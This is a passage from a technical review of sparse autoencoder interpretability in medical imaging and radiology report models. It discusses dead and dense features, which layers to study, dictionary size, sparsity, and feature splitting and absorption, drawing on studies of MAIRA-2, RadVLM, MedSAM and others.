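RadVLM's rates are harder to attribute to surplus features. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained ten autoencoders, one per layer, and found that 63.9% of features never activated at the first layer and 77% to 85% never did at the others. Reconstructions stayed close to the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. The dictionary has eight times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. At the four layers the team edits, however, only about 5,000 to 7,400 features ever activate, which is 1.2 to 1.8 times the number of dimensions.

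The most likely cause is scarce training data. The 3,000 studies, with reports capped at 512 tokens, yield at most about 1.5 million activations, so each feature can be active 3,000 times on average in one pass, compared with 540,000 for MAIRA-2. Naihin and Stambler's results on general language models also suggest this. None of their 65,536 features was dead after training on 500 million tokens. In another comparison, presumably one of their shorter runs of 2 to 50 million tokens, 77.4% were dead, and tripling the dictionary size raised the share to 89.4%. But the medical studies also differ in model, autoencoder type and sparsity, so comparing their three rates doesn't isolate the effect of data.

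### What this means for rare diseases

A feature that rarely activates gets few updates and has little effect on the loss, which is averaged over all inputs. An autoencoder can therefore score well without representing a very rare disease. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes the same problem in language models. An autoencoder trained on broad text uses its fixed number of features for frequent, generic patterns, and training on medical text alone shifts them toward medical patterns. In radiology, the frequent, generic patterns are normal lungs and stock phrases.

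Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to counter this by guaranteeing each group of diseases a minimum number of studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys stronger measures. Specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts, as does tilted risk, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. Group Bias Adaptation instead steers features toward target activation frequencies. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, it recovered all of them when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they didn't. Good targets would be hard to set in medicine, because hospitals know roughly how common each disease is but not how many tokens a model represents it on.

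Rare features that still activate after training are also harder to test. MAIRA-2's feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high) was active on 159 of the 500,000 sampled tokens, or 0.03%. Its detection score was 0.97, among the highest in the dictionary. The test was meant to use 100 active examples from the half of the patients reserved for scoring, but this feature probably had fewer. Bouzid and colleagues also had too few active examples for other features, and saw no link between an imbalanced test set and the score.

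Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is missing, because a narrower feature may have absorbed it or several features may share it. A hospital that finds no "pneumothorax" feature therefore can't conclude that the model is unable to recognise a collapsed lung.

### Features that are almost always active

At the other extreme, dense features are active on more than 10% of tokens, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. An average MAIRA-2 feature is active on 1.6% of tokens. The two densest that Bouzid and colleagues describe are active on 99.3% and 86.8%, with detection scores of 0.40 and 0.67. Across the whole dictionary, the team found no correlation between density and score, although comparing these two features with the hemidiaphragm feature might suggest that dense features are harder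 to explain.

The scoring method may hide part of any such relation. For the feature at 99.3%, a judge who always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.996 on randomly chosen tokens. On the balanced test used for MAIRA-2, that judge would get 0.67, the same score as the feature at 86.8%. That feature's label, about detailed comparison with earlier images, may therefore not help the judge at all. OpenAI's researchers found the opposite distortion when they used a simpler method that describes features as word patterns, which made very dense features appear easy to explain.

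Detection scoring also tests only whether a feature is active. For a feature that is nearly always active, most of the information must be in how strongly it activates, and describing that doesn't improve a label's score.

### Artefact or signal?

Some researchers regard dense (frequently active) features as a flaw of training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed changing the sparsity penalty so that these features disappear. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that they might be the axes of something the model represents all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer features could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

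Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an accident of training. They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense features span, set that part of every activation to zero and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, it learned about as many dense features as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features. If density were an accident of training, dense features should have reappeared whichever subspace was removed.

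The geometry suggests why these features are so often active. Sun and colleagues score how closely feature $i$ resembles the mirror image of another feature:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(W_{enc,i}, W_{enc,j}) \cdot \cos(W_{dec,i}, W_{dec,j})$$

When two features point in opposite directions, both cosines are near −1 and their product is near 1. The product was above 0.9 for most features active on more than 30% of tokens. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as a token's position in the sentence. Since every token has a position, one of the two is nearly always active.

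Position is one of six kinds of dense feature that Sun and colleagues identify. Others promote words with a particular first letter, respond to nouns and verbs, or regulate how confident the next prediction is. The most awkward kind to label follows the topic of the current text, so no fixed label could score well on it. For example, one pair of opposed features separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the team strengthened such features, a language model judging the results was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases if it was given examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% if the examples came from other texts.

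The evidence for real signal has limits. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their removal test shows that the density comes from the activations, which isn't the same as showing that the model uses it. Naihin and Stambler give a reason for doubt. In their standard autoencoder, the features without a counterpart in their own version were active 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. Yet the model's layers rescale each vector before reading it, so length has little effect on what the model does. Swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors changed the output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. Their remedy scores features mainly by direction:

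$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{enc,i}$$

The exponent $a$ is learned during training and settled near 0.26. A value of 1 would restore the usual dependence on length, and 0 would remove it. A single feature of the new autoencoder identified a labelled concept with 81% accuracy, up from 67%, but the share of features a language model could explain stayed at about 20%. These results only partly support the artefact interpretation, because features that respond to length aren't necessarily dense.

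The two readings are more compatible than they appear. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained from different random initializations learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different features. The subspace is therefore a property of the model, although its division into individual features is arbitrary. Naming these features one by one makes little sense, but deleting them discards real information.

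In radiology, the report template is the obvious candidate for a real dense signal, since most reports cover the same organs in much the same words. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe two RadVLM features, #5872 and #16965, as dense template features that activate across nearly all studies. Their counts support this only for #5872, which responds to phrases such as "The lungs are clear" and appears in all 9,951 validation studies. Feature #16965 appears in just 290. Although #5872 occurs in every report, it is active on only about four tokens in each, so unless the reports are very short it falls below the 10% of tokens that Sun and colleagues require to call a feature dense. It still seems to matter, because switching it off added 0.28 false findings per report in a test on 100 studies.

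MAIRA-2's two densest features remain unexplained. They can't be an opposed pair, since features active on 99.3% and 86.8% of tokens must overlap on at least 86%. The denser one behaves almost like a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. It may mark text: Bouzid and colleagues kept only one token per image, so roughly 1% of their tokens are visual, and the feature is inactive on 0.7%. Anyone can check this by listing the tokens on which the feature is off in the released autoencoder. Repeating Sun and colleagues' removal test would take a new training run, but it would show whether MAIRA-2's dense features come from the model.

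## How does the choice of layer change what is found?

Every MAIRA-2 feature described so far comes from layer 15 of the language model's 32. An autoencoder trained at layer 5 or layer 28 would learn a different dictionary, because the residual stream holds different information at each depth. The model predicts the next token from the stream after the last layer, so by then much of the information in the stream relates to that prediction.

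At the word "effusion" in "no pleural effusion", the residual stream in an early layer probably represents little more than the word and its near neighbours. In middle layers, it may also represent that the finding is absent and whether the image is consistent with that. Close to the output, it mostly represents which token to write next.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found some of this progression in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. They had language models describe the features at four layers and counted the most common words in the descriptions. For image features, these included "fluffy" and "vehicle" at layer 5 and whole scenes such as "airport" and "stadium" at layer 10. For text features, they included themes such as "betrayal" and "biblical" at layer 20. The image features fit the progression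 less well, since their common words at layer 20 include "foot" and "head".

Depth also matters inside an image encoder. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, using the single vector that summarises the whole image. In early layers, this vector carried almost no information. At layer 24, most features were active either on one class of object or on a mix of unrelated classes. At layer 36, 90 features each matched a broader category exactly, such as whales or woodwind instruments. These are under 1% of the layer's dictionary, but they support using a late layer when the autoencoder gets only one vector per image, as Renzulli and colleagues did with MedCLIP's final embedding.

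### Where image and text meet

In a report-generating model, the middle layers of the language model are harder to judge because their role depends on where the model combines the image with the text. The general-purpose model closest to MAIRA-2 in this literature is LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which uses the same language model, Vicuna 7B. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at its layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Human raters separately described the images and the text that activated a feature, and the feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth. The sample was small (apparently 25 features per layer) and the percentages appear only in a chart, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size.

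Rajaram and colleagues also tested at which layer LLaVA-NeXT no longer depends on its image tokens. They set the vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer and had a language model rate the coherence of the resulting description. In early layers this ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference. They conclude that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then. Coherence is a weak test of that, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also be rated coherent. Their steering results are better evidence. Pushing the image tokens of some hay bales toward "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, and such edits had less effect in deeper layers.

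If MAIRA-2 works the same way, layer 15 lies just after this transfer. Bouzid and colleagues kept only one of each image's 1,369 visual tokens, which would then matter less because the text tokens would already contain the findings. But MAIRA-2's different image encoder or its radiology training could move the transfer to another layer. Repeating the deletion test on MAIRA-2 would show where the transfer happens, preferably by counting clinical errors instead of scoring coherence.

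In some models, image and text don't merge gradually. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) sorted each layer's activations into 8,192 groups of similar vectors instead of using sparse autoencoders. They called a group mixed if neither image tokens nor text tokens made up 80% of it.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0% mixed (layer 8) | 0.6% (layer 16) | 5.7% (layer 29) |
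| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.7% mixed (layer 9) | 0.7% (layer 18) | 1.5% (layer 27) |

LLaVA-1.5 receives image features only at the input, whereas Qwen3-VL also receives them at several early layers. Kachko and colleagues think this explains why Qwen3-VL mixes image and text early. The radiology model RadVLM is based on Qwen3-VL 8B, so its middle layers may combine image and text to a different degree than those of MAIRA-2. A layer number that works for one of these models is therefore weak evidence about which layer will work for the other.

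### Features that serve only one kind of input

In Liao and her colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL, the share of features that respond to both images and text falls with depth, which seems to contradict *Line of Sight*. The table gives the shares for their ordinary TopK autoencoders, excluding the few features that the language models could not describe. The last row, the product of two of their figures, is the share of features that respond to both and mean the same thing in each.

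| Features that respond to | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Images only | 17.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Text only | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Images and text, with the same meaning | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |

Much of the contradiction comes from different definitions of "multimodal". The raters in *Line of Sight* counted a feature as multimodal only if its two meanings matched, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where the values barely change with depth. The two studies still disagree, but they also used very different autoencoders, with about five active features per token for LLaVA-NeXT and 256 for Qwen2.5-VL.

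The autoencoder's design can change these shares a great deal. Liao and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty that encourages each feature to stay within one region of the image. At layer 15 of the same model, the share of features responding to both images and text dropped from 68% to 40%. A figure like "68% multimodal" therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

Features that respond to only one kind of input cause two problems in a model that writes reports. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for the appearance of an effusion on image tokens and another for the word "effusion". A labelling model that receives only text, as GPT-4o did for MAIRA-2, has no evidence from which to label the visual feature. Switching off the feature for the word would also not switch off the visual one. Rajaram and colleagues found a similar separation when they computed directions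 for objects from text and added them to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens. These directions changed the descriptions no better than random ones did, while directions computed from images worked well.

### Four layers of RadVLM

Among medical report-generating models, RadVLM has the most published detail on individual layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained autoencoders at ten of its 36 layers, then edited layers 8, 16, 20 and 24. They give separate reasons for leaving out the earliest and latest layers, but neither reason is fully convincing.

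By the paper's own measurements, the autoencoders reconstruct the early layers better than any of the four edited layers, although the paper says they reconstruct the early layers poorly. The cosine similarity between original and reconstruction is 0.993 at layer 0 and 0.992 at layer 4, compared with 0.969 to 0.985 at the edited layers. The early layers may well contain little clinical information to edit, as the paper also argues, but good reconstruction can't show whether they do. Qwen3-VL mixes image and text early, which is a reason to check those layers.

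The team argues that an edit would hardly register in the late layers because the activation vectors there are so long. Their average length grows from 128 at layer 24 to 244 at layer 28 and 1,412 at layer 35. This argument assumes that edits have a fixed size, but the team's edits set a feature to zero, which removes whatever that feature contributed. If the feature supplied 5% of the vector's length, the edit removes 5%, however long the vector is. The argument would still hold if the extra length came from a few dominant features with no clinical meaning. Editing layer 28 and counting the errors would test this more directly. The team's own comparison, on 200 validation studies, covered only combinations of the four chosen layers, and editing all four worked best.

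The features' effects also differ by layer. The team switched off 500 preselected features per layer, one at a time, on 100 studies. At layer 24, 494 of the 500 raised the number of false findings when switched off. At layer 16, 368 raised it and 100 lowered it. For wrong severity, the effects were fairly balanced at layer 8, where switching off 234 of the features lowered the errors and switching off 184 raised them. At layer 16, 450 lowered them and 14 raised them.

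The strongest single features show a pattern too:

| Layer | Largest rise in false findings per report | Largest rise in missing findings per report |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

The unedited RadVLM averages about 1.6 false findings and 2.4 omissions per report on the test set. Later layers seem to matter more for preventing false findings, and earlier layers for including real ones. This would fit the general view that the model's output takes its final form in the late layers.

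The lopsided counts need more caution because the team compared all 500 features with the same unedited reports. Severity errors are rare, at about 0.27 per report on the test set, so 100 reports contain only around 27. If the unedited reports happened to have a few more than usual, almost any disturbance to the text would appear to reduce them. That alone wouldn't explain why layers 8 and 16 differ, since the same 100 studies were presumably used for both, but edits at layer 16 may disturb the text more. Switching off randomly chosen features at each layer would show how much of the 450 to 14 split is specific to the preselected ones.

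### Early, middle and deep layers in cancer segmentation

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison of layer depths in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, which studies MedSAM, an image-only model that outlines structures in medical images. They adapted it to outline prostate tumours on MRI and pancreatic tumours on CT, and asked whether its internal features reveal when an outline is wrong. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the one drawn by experts.

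The team trained a separate autoencoder on image patches at each of six layers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11), with 1,536 features per layer and eight active at a time. A classifier then used the features from all the chosen layers to predict whether an outline had failed. It also scored individual patches, so the team could delete the suspicious parts of an outline and measure whether the rest fitted better. On average, failed outlines had fewer and weaker active features than successful ones.

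The team then repeated the test with only some of the layers. The Dice score measures how well the corrected outline overlaps with the expert one, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Layers used | Failure detection (F1, out of 100) | Dice score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1 and 3) | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Middle (5 and 7) | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Deep (9 and 11) | 57.6 | 49.6 |
| All six | 63.5 | 50.1 |

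Ma and colleagues write that the middle layers excel at segmentation quality, but in their figures the deep layers score higher on both measures. The Dice scores are too close to rank the layers reliably without margins of error. The differences in failure detection are large enough to take more seriously.

Using all six layers gave the best result, and the team concludes that different depths supply complementary information. The classifier with all six layers also had three times as many features, 9,216 against 3,072, which could account for some of the gain. But doubling the dictionary size at every layer didn't improve detection, so the number of features is probably not the main reason.

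Deep layers predict failure best here, probably because they lie closest to the outline that the classifier evaluates. Another depth might work better for studying something further from the output, such as how the model processes a user's wording.

### Choosing the layer that predicts best

*PSF-Med* studied MedGemma 4B, which sometimes changes its yes-or-no answer when a user rewords a question. The study focused on layer 17 of 34 because a feature there, number 3818, best predicted these flips. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped case scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, was 0.76 at layer 17, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25.

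There is a good argument for choosing a layer this way. A layer whose features don't predict the behaviour is unlikely to help explain it, and a measurement on the model itself is better evidence than a layer number borrowed from another model. The danger is that the winning score is partly luck. With $n_1$ flipped and $n_2$ stable cases, the AUC of a useless feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

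$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

*PSF-Med* has 158 flipped cases. With an equal number of stable ones, $\sigma$ is about 0.033. The best of seven independent useless features, one from each layer compared, would average about 0.54, while the best of the 16,384 features in a single layer's dictionary would average about 0.63. So picking the feature inflates the score far more than picking the layer does. Luck alone is unlikely to produce layer 17's score of 0.76, but its lead over layer 19, which scored 0.73, is only about one standard deviation.

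A bigger flaw in the comparison between layers is that it follows feature 3818 from layer to layer, although each layer has its own autoencoder with its own numbering. Feature 3818 at layer 10 may be unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17. Yet the scores rise and fall smoothly around layer 17, which would be odd for unrelated features. The researchers may instead have run layer 17's autoencoder on the other layers' activations. That would explain the smooth pattern, but it would also make the peak unsurprising, because an autoencoder fits its own layer best. A fair comparison would use the best feature from each layer's own autoencoder.

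To account for luck, researchers could choose the layer and feature on one set of patients and report the score on another. *PSF-Med* doesn't report such a split for its choice of layer. It did find that switching off feature 3818 also reduced flips on X-rays from a second hospital, so the feature is unlikely to be a fluke, but this doesn't show that layer 17 was the best place to look. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues were stricter with RadVLM, fixing their settings on validation studies and running the test set once. In the cancer segmentation study, a failure detector trained on one set of prostate scans reached an AUC of 0.74 on a separate set, while measures based on the model's confidence stayed between 0.48 and 0.53.

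Even a sound predictive score doesn't show which layer to edit. In LLaVA-NeXT, simple classifiers could recognise the object in a picture from the image tokens at layers throughout the language model, but steering those tokens had less effect in deeper layers, because the model had largely stopped using the information by then. Researchers who want to change a model's report therefore need to compare how much edits at each layer affect the output, as well as how well each layer predicts.

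### What it would cost to cover every layer

Testing the autoencoders' features takes far more computing time than training the autoencoders. For RadVLM, training all ten took less than one GPU-hour (an hour on one graphics processor), and collecting the activations took about six. Testing features by switching them off took about 20 GPU-hours for four layers, or five per layer, which is why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues left out layer 12, even though the autoencoder reconstructed it about as well as the others. At that rate, testing 500 features at each of the 36 layers would take about 180 GPU-hours, roughly half the 350 that an earlier project by some of the same researchers needed to improve RadVLM by reinforcement learning.

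Covering all 32 layers of MAIRA-2 would take more resources because its training set is much larger. At two bytes per number, the 34.7 million activations from one layer fill about 284 gigabytes, and those from all 32 would fill about nine terabytes. Dictionaries of the present size would also produce 524,288 features to label. Running several autoencoders alongside a finished model is less demanding. The six autoencoders in the segmentation study added 3.7% to the time per image, although the complete failure detector added 40%.

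Many of the extra features from additional layers would be near-copies. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a concept present at layer 14 is likely to be present at layer 15 too, under a different feature number. Labelling both would waste money, but avoiding this would require first matching the features by comparing their directions or the inputs that activate them.

A less demanding plan is to train autoencoders at many layers but label only a random sample of a few hundred features from each. For MAIRA-2, this would show whether the finding that 1.8% of features have good labels holds across the model or only at layer 15.

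## How large should the dictionary be, and how sparse?

At any layer, researchers must also decide how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active at once (k). Raising either number improves the reconstruction, because a larger dictionary can contain everything a smaller one does, and a larger k lets the autoencoder combine more features on each input. If reconstruction were the only goal, researchers would make both numbers as large as their hardware allows.

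The gains from a larger dictionary shrink quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the small language model GPT-2, with 35 to 44 features active per token. Increasing the dictionary from 768 to 12,288 features reduced the reconstruction error from 2.72 to 1.46, but a further increase to 98,304 reduced it only to 1.14.

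The gains from a larger dictionary can also stop altogether. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits with ten active features per image. Beyond a certain dictionary size, reconstruction stopped improving for the ordinary designs. They attribute this to the encoder, which scores all features in one step and works well only if the features' directions are nearly at right angles. Their alternative, matching pursuit, picks the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. With this method, reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew.

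### Pleural effusion and left pleural effusion

A larger dictionary can also change what the features mean. Suppose a model represents a pleural effusion by the direction $(1, 0)$ and "on the left" by $(0, 1)$. A left effusion then has the activation $(1, 1)$ and any other effusion has $(1, 0)$. If half of all effusions are on the left, an autoencoder with two features can reconstruct every case perfectly in at least two ways:

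| Features | Active on a left effusion | Active on another effusion | Average number active | Average penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" and "left" | both | "effusion" | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| "effusion" and "left effusion" | "left effusion" only | "effusion" | 1 | 0.12 |

The second solution is sparser, so training favours it. Its narrow feature points along $(0.71, 0.71)$, which already includes the effusion, so the general "effusion" feature can stay inactive when the effusion is on the left. This is called absorption. If another feature took over the right-sided effusions, the general feature could disappear, which is called splitting. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but training still favours the sparser solution because it frees one of the $k$ active slots for another feature.

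Each narrow feature may be easy to understand, but relying on the general one causes errors. A researcher who switches off "effusion" to remove effusions from reports would leave the left-sided ones in, and one who uses it to count effusions would miss half of them.

Detection scoring can easily miss such a gap. Suppose a balanced test has 200 examples, and five of the 100 inactive ones show left effusions. A judge given the label "pleural effusion" classifies every example correctly except those five, which gives an F1 of 0.98. The label is wrong for half of all effusions, but it scores almost perfectly because left effusions are rare among randomly chosen inactive examples.

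The MedCLIP autoencoder may contain a real case of splitting. Of the 21 labels that Renzulli and colleagues list as the most accurate, five concern pleural effusions. Four specify the right side and one the left, and none covers effusions in general. Two of the right-sided labels are nearly identical, and both mention loculations (pockets of trapped fluid). However, MedGemma was instructed to make its labels as specific as possible, so some of the narrowness may come from the labelling. A general effusion feature could also exist but have missed the list's 70% accuracy threshold.

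MAIRA-2 has a feature with a general label, "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies", with an F1 of 0.84. Checking it for gaps would require looking for reports of effusions on which it does not activate. Bouzid and colleagues also counted seven apparent repetitions among the 61 features scoring above 0.85. Among lower-scoring features, 17 share one label about comparing current and earlier images, with an F1 of 0.50. Recall was consistently higher than precision, meaning that the judge tended to mark too many examples as active. Feature splitting would produce this pattern by making features narrower than their labels, but so would vague labels from GPT-4o.

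### The size and sparsity tests on MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues tried expansion factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 (dictionaries of 8,192 to 65,536 features) and k values of 32, 64, 128 and 256. Reconstruction was best at the largest expansion factor and the largest k, and a k of 256 also left the fewest dead features. They used a k of 256 but chose an expansion factor of 4 as a compromise between reconstruction, sparsity and the cost of labelling.

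These tests are weak evidence for the best dictionary size or k. Reconstruction tends to improve as either grows, so comparing reconstruction will usually favour the largest value tested. Counting dead features also favours a large k, because more features are active on each token and so receive updates. A k of 512 might well have scored better than 256. Neither measure shows whether the features are easier to understand, and a large k makes each token harder to explain because a reader must consider more features.

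Other researchers can study the effect of dictionary size further with the three autoencoders that Microsoft Research released. Using the labels supplied for factors 2 and 4, they can check whether the share of well-labelled features rises or falls between 8,192 and 16,384 features. They can also follow one concept through all three sizes by comparing feature directions, which needs no labels. If a single effusion feature at factor 2 has several close neighbours at factor 8, the concept has probably split. They can't use these autoencoders to compare sparsity levels, because all three have a k of 256.

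### Why the chosen sizes differ so much

In the cancer segmentation study, Ma and colleagues got the best results from a much smaller dictionary. They compared two sizes at three levels of sparsity and measured how well the features revealed failed tumour outlines:

| Features per layer | F1 with 4 active | F1 with 8 active | F1 with 16 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| 3,072 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 62.6 |

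They suggest that medical images are more structured than ordinary photographs and therefore need fewer features. But the pattern is irregular. Eight active features work best for the smaller dictionary and worst for the larger one, and with 16 active the two sizes are nearly tied. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

In another segmentation study, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026, *Med-SegLens*) compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 for models that outline brain tumours on MRI. They chose 16, with 32 active features, whereas Ma and colleagues' best dictionary had a factor of 2. A factor of 8 gave broad features that were harder to interpret, while a factor of 32 split features and left many more of them dead. They found some splitting useful because several features for the same tumour region distinguished its location, its size and whether it was diffuse or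 compact.

| Study | Sizes compared | Size chosen | Active per input | Main basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 1,536 and 3,072 | 1,536 | 8 | detecting failed outlines |
| Ahmed and colleagues | factors 8, 16 and 32 | factor 16 | 32 | how interpretable the features were |
| Renzulli and colleagues | several settings | 8,192 | about 16 | training loss and match with clinical classes |
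| Wesp and colleagues | 1,024 to 8,192 | 8,192 | 40 or 160 | consistent anatomy and usefulness for recognising it |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 8,192 to 65,536 | 16,384 | 256 | reconstruction, sparsity and labelling cost |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | no comparison in the main search | 32,768 | 64 | fixed in advance |

The type of data probably explains some of the spread. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to three types of records from patients who had abdominal CT scans, and obtained 3,315 features from the radiology reports, 343 from the scans and 627 from laboratory tests. Each type also had its own encoder, so the encoders may explain part of the difference. A larger count doesn't mean more useful features. The 343 image features had 2,251 significant associations with later disease, while the 3,315 report features had 858.

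Differences in sparsity may be partly due to the attachment point. A patch covers a small part of an image and may need only a few features, while a token in a report-writing model can carry information from the image, the prompt and the preceding text. Consistent with this, the lowest figure in the table, eight, is for patches, and the highest, 256, is for tokens. The model being studied must also matter, because Wesp and colleagues ended up with 160 active features for one image encoder and 40 for another, using the same images and one vector per image in both cases.

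The most convincing explanation for the differences in dictionary size is that studies used different selection criteria. Larger dictionaries give better reconstruction but take more work to label. In Ma and colleagues' study, doubling the size of the dictionaries doubled the number of inputs to the failure detector, to 18,432. With only 1,200 prostate scans for training, the extra inputs may have made overfitting more likely even if the features were no worse.

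Clinical classes can also be a weak criterion for choosing a dictionary's size and sparsity, though they seem more relevant than reconstruction. Renzulli and colleagues used entropy to measure how each feature's correlations were spread over 14 classes. Entropy is lower when a feature is tied to fewer classes. The average was 2.25 for the autoencoder and 2.38 for MedCLIP's raw embedding, equivalent to even spreads over 4.8 and 5.2 classes, so the chosen autoencoder's features were only slightly more specific on average. Increasing sparsity further eventually raised the entropy, perhaps because too few features remained active to describe the image.

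The nominal sizes also exaggerate the range, because many features never activate. RadVLM's dictionaries are nominally four times the size of MedCLIP's, but at the edited layers they have at most 1.3 times as many features in use. Splitting could also distort RadVLM's results, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested features by switching them off one at a time. If effusions are split across four features, switching off any one may change little, and the test could miss all four.

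### How much do ten features capture?

Wesp and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of dictionary sizes on medical images. They used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans made at ten institutions, and kept the scans from three institutions for testing. They encoded the images with BiomedParse, a model built for biomedical images that produces vectors with 1,536 entries, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model whose vectors have 1,024.

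For each encoder, the team trained Matryoshka autoencoders with every combination of four dictionary sizes and eight sparsity patterns, 32 in all. They then ranked the combinations by how consistently the best features picked out the same organs, and by how much of the original embedding's ability to recognise anatomy the sparse features preserved.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, lowest to highest | 0.890 to 0.941 | 0.649 to 0.841 |
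| AUC of the original embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Share of that AUC kept by the best sparse dictionary | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| Share kept by ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Share of the advantage over chance kept by ten features | 73% | 61% |

The last row is a recalculation relative to chance, because a coin flip has an AUC of 0.5 and would already "keep" 55% of BiomedParse's 0.907. Ten features reach about 0.80, so they preserve 73% of the embedding's advantage over a coin flip, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536. Similarly, in the team's image search, matching images by their five strongest features worked 97.7% as well as using BiomedParse's whole embedding. But a single feature already scored 0.93 on that measure, compared with 0.98 for the whole embedding, so the measure leaves little room to tell a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

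For both encoders, the best-scoring dictionary had 8,192 features, the largest size tested. As with MAIRA-2, an even larger dictionary might therefore have scored better. The consistency measure also favors large dictionaries, because it averages only the ten best features. The ten best of 8,192 will tend to score higher than the ten best of 1,024, even if the typical feature is no better.

Enlarging the dictionary added many features with consistent anatomy but lowered their share. Wesp and colleagues note that the last level of the nested dictionary holds most of these features, 2,610 of 3,682 for BiomedParse and 2,361 of 3,577 for DINOv3. But that level also holds three quarters of the dictionary. About 42% of its features are consistent for BiomedParse and 38% for DINOv3, compared with 52% and 59% of the first 2,048 features.

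Sparser settings made the best features more consistent but less useful for recognising anatomy. With BiomedParse, the setting that ranked first for consistency ranked twelfth for recognition. The team chose 160 active features, a compromise that ranked second for consistency and third for recognition.

The ten-feature result shows that a few features from a large dictionary can do much of what these tasks require, not that a dictionary needs only ten features. The tasks concern normal anatomy, and the dataset excludes disease, so it can't show how many features a model needs for small effusions, rare tumours or misplaced tubes. A large dictionary can still lack needed features. BiomedParse's dictionary of 8,192 features had none specific to abdominal CT, and a search for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient returned chest images. DINOv3's dictionary was the same size but had three such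 features, and the same search found the right part of the body.

### What nested dictionaries fix

The Matryoshka design is meant to let a dictionary grow without losing its general features. For the two-feature effusion example, with a first level that contains only the "effusion" feature, the nested loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - z_1 w_1\|^2 + \|x - (z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2)\|^2 + \lambda (z_1 + z_2)$$

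where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the directions of the two features. The first term requires the general feature to reconstruct the activation alone.

On a left effusion, $(1, 1)$, an active "effusion" feature gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves an error of 1. With absorption, the feature is inactive and the error is 2. Other effusions cause no error in either case, so the averages are 0.5 and 1. The second term is zero for both solutions, so adding the penalties from before gives a total loss of 0.65 for separate features and 1.12 for absorption. The nested loss is therefore 0.47 lower for separate features, whereas the ordinary loss was 0.03 lower for absorption.

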